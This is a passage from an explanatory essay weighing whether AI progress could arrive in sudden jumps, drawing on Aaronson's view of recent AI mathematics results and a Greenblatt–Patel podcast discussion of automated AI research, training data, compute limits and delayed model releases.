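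A jump in mathematics also doesn't automatically give chip designers anything to use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which computers use constantly to process signals. In theory it needs fewer steps than the standard method, but the saving is so slight that Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. But he expects the new ideas to have practical value once people, or other AI systems, understand them well enough to apply them.

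A jump in chip design seems most likely where the conditions resemble those in mathematics. One such case is the earlier example of a new model and a new chip that are useful only together, since neither team can sell its half alone. An AI system that could design both might produce a gain equal to a few years of past progress at once. To equal ten years of progress, the gain would have to be about a hundred times as large as the threefold gain in that example.

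### Five years of progress in one?

AI research falls between mathematics and chip design. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that he expects AI to be able to do all of AI research by about 2030 or 2031 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*). His median guess is that the following year would bring as much progress as four or five years at the present rate.

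Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways easier to learn than mathematics. Companies can give a model thousands of small tasks, such as training a tiny network as quickly as possible, and score the results automatically. Progress towards halving the training time can be measured along the way, while a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is close. Improvements to AI also tend to add up without interfering with one another.

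These are good reasons to expect fast progress, but also to expect smooth progress. If a model can measure that it is halfway to a goal, it can usually make use of what it has achieved so far. Researchers are then less likely to see no progress for years and then all of it in one week, as some mathematicians did.

Patel questioned how much of AI research works this way. He pointed out that AI has solved many specific problems in mathematics but has not founded a new field like group theory, the study of symmetry. He thinks AI research needs some ideas of that sort, such as the 2020 discovery of scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Greenblatt answered that the deepest ideas in machine learning are shallow compared with those in mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws in a few minutes. In his view, researchers depend much more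 on good instincts about the details of experiments.

They also disagreed about data. Patel argued that companies have paid experts enormous sums to write examples and exercises for the models, and that this explains much of their progress in programming. He argued that an AI working alone would lack such material for running a chip factory or negotiating a treaty. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing power as on data, and that the models increasingly build their own exercises. He expects them to learn a job at a company such as TSMC mainly by doing it, as a clever new employee would.

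Computing power is the more serious obstacle. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Greenblatt thinks Claude Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many. An automated research team that had to repeat that progress in one year couldn't wait for a thousand times as many chips, so all of the progress would have to come from better methods. Greenblatt estimates that today's methods, with GPT-3's computing power, would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. So without more computing power, more than six years of improvements in methods would have produced roughly three years of overall progress. He thinks five years of overall progress without the extra chips would take about eight years' worth of improvements in methods.

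Greenblatt thinks the largest experiments are the most likely bottleneck. A company can afford only a few of them, so a model gets little practice at deciding which to run. Some large training runs have reportedly failed because of small mistakes that were very hard to find. Greenblatt expects models to become good at finding such mistakes, because researchers can plant errors in small programs and train a model to spot them. Patel, who had long doubted that AI progress could speed up this much, concluded that Greenblatt made a pretty good case.

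Even Greenblatt's scenario need not involve a large discontinuity. If five years of progress arrived in 12 equal monthly steps, each step would equal five months of progress. For one model to be ten years ahead of the trend, a company would have to progress at this rate for two years without releasing anything.

Companies do hold models back, though. Patel recalled that Anthropic's employees could use Mythos in February 2026, but the public had to wait until about the end of June. At five years of progress per year, a four-month delay would hide 20 months of progress. People outside the company would then see one large jump where its engineers had seen a series of small improvements.
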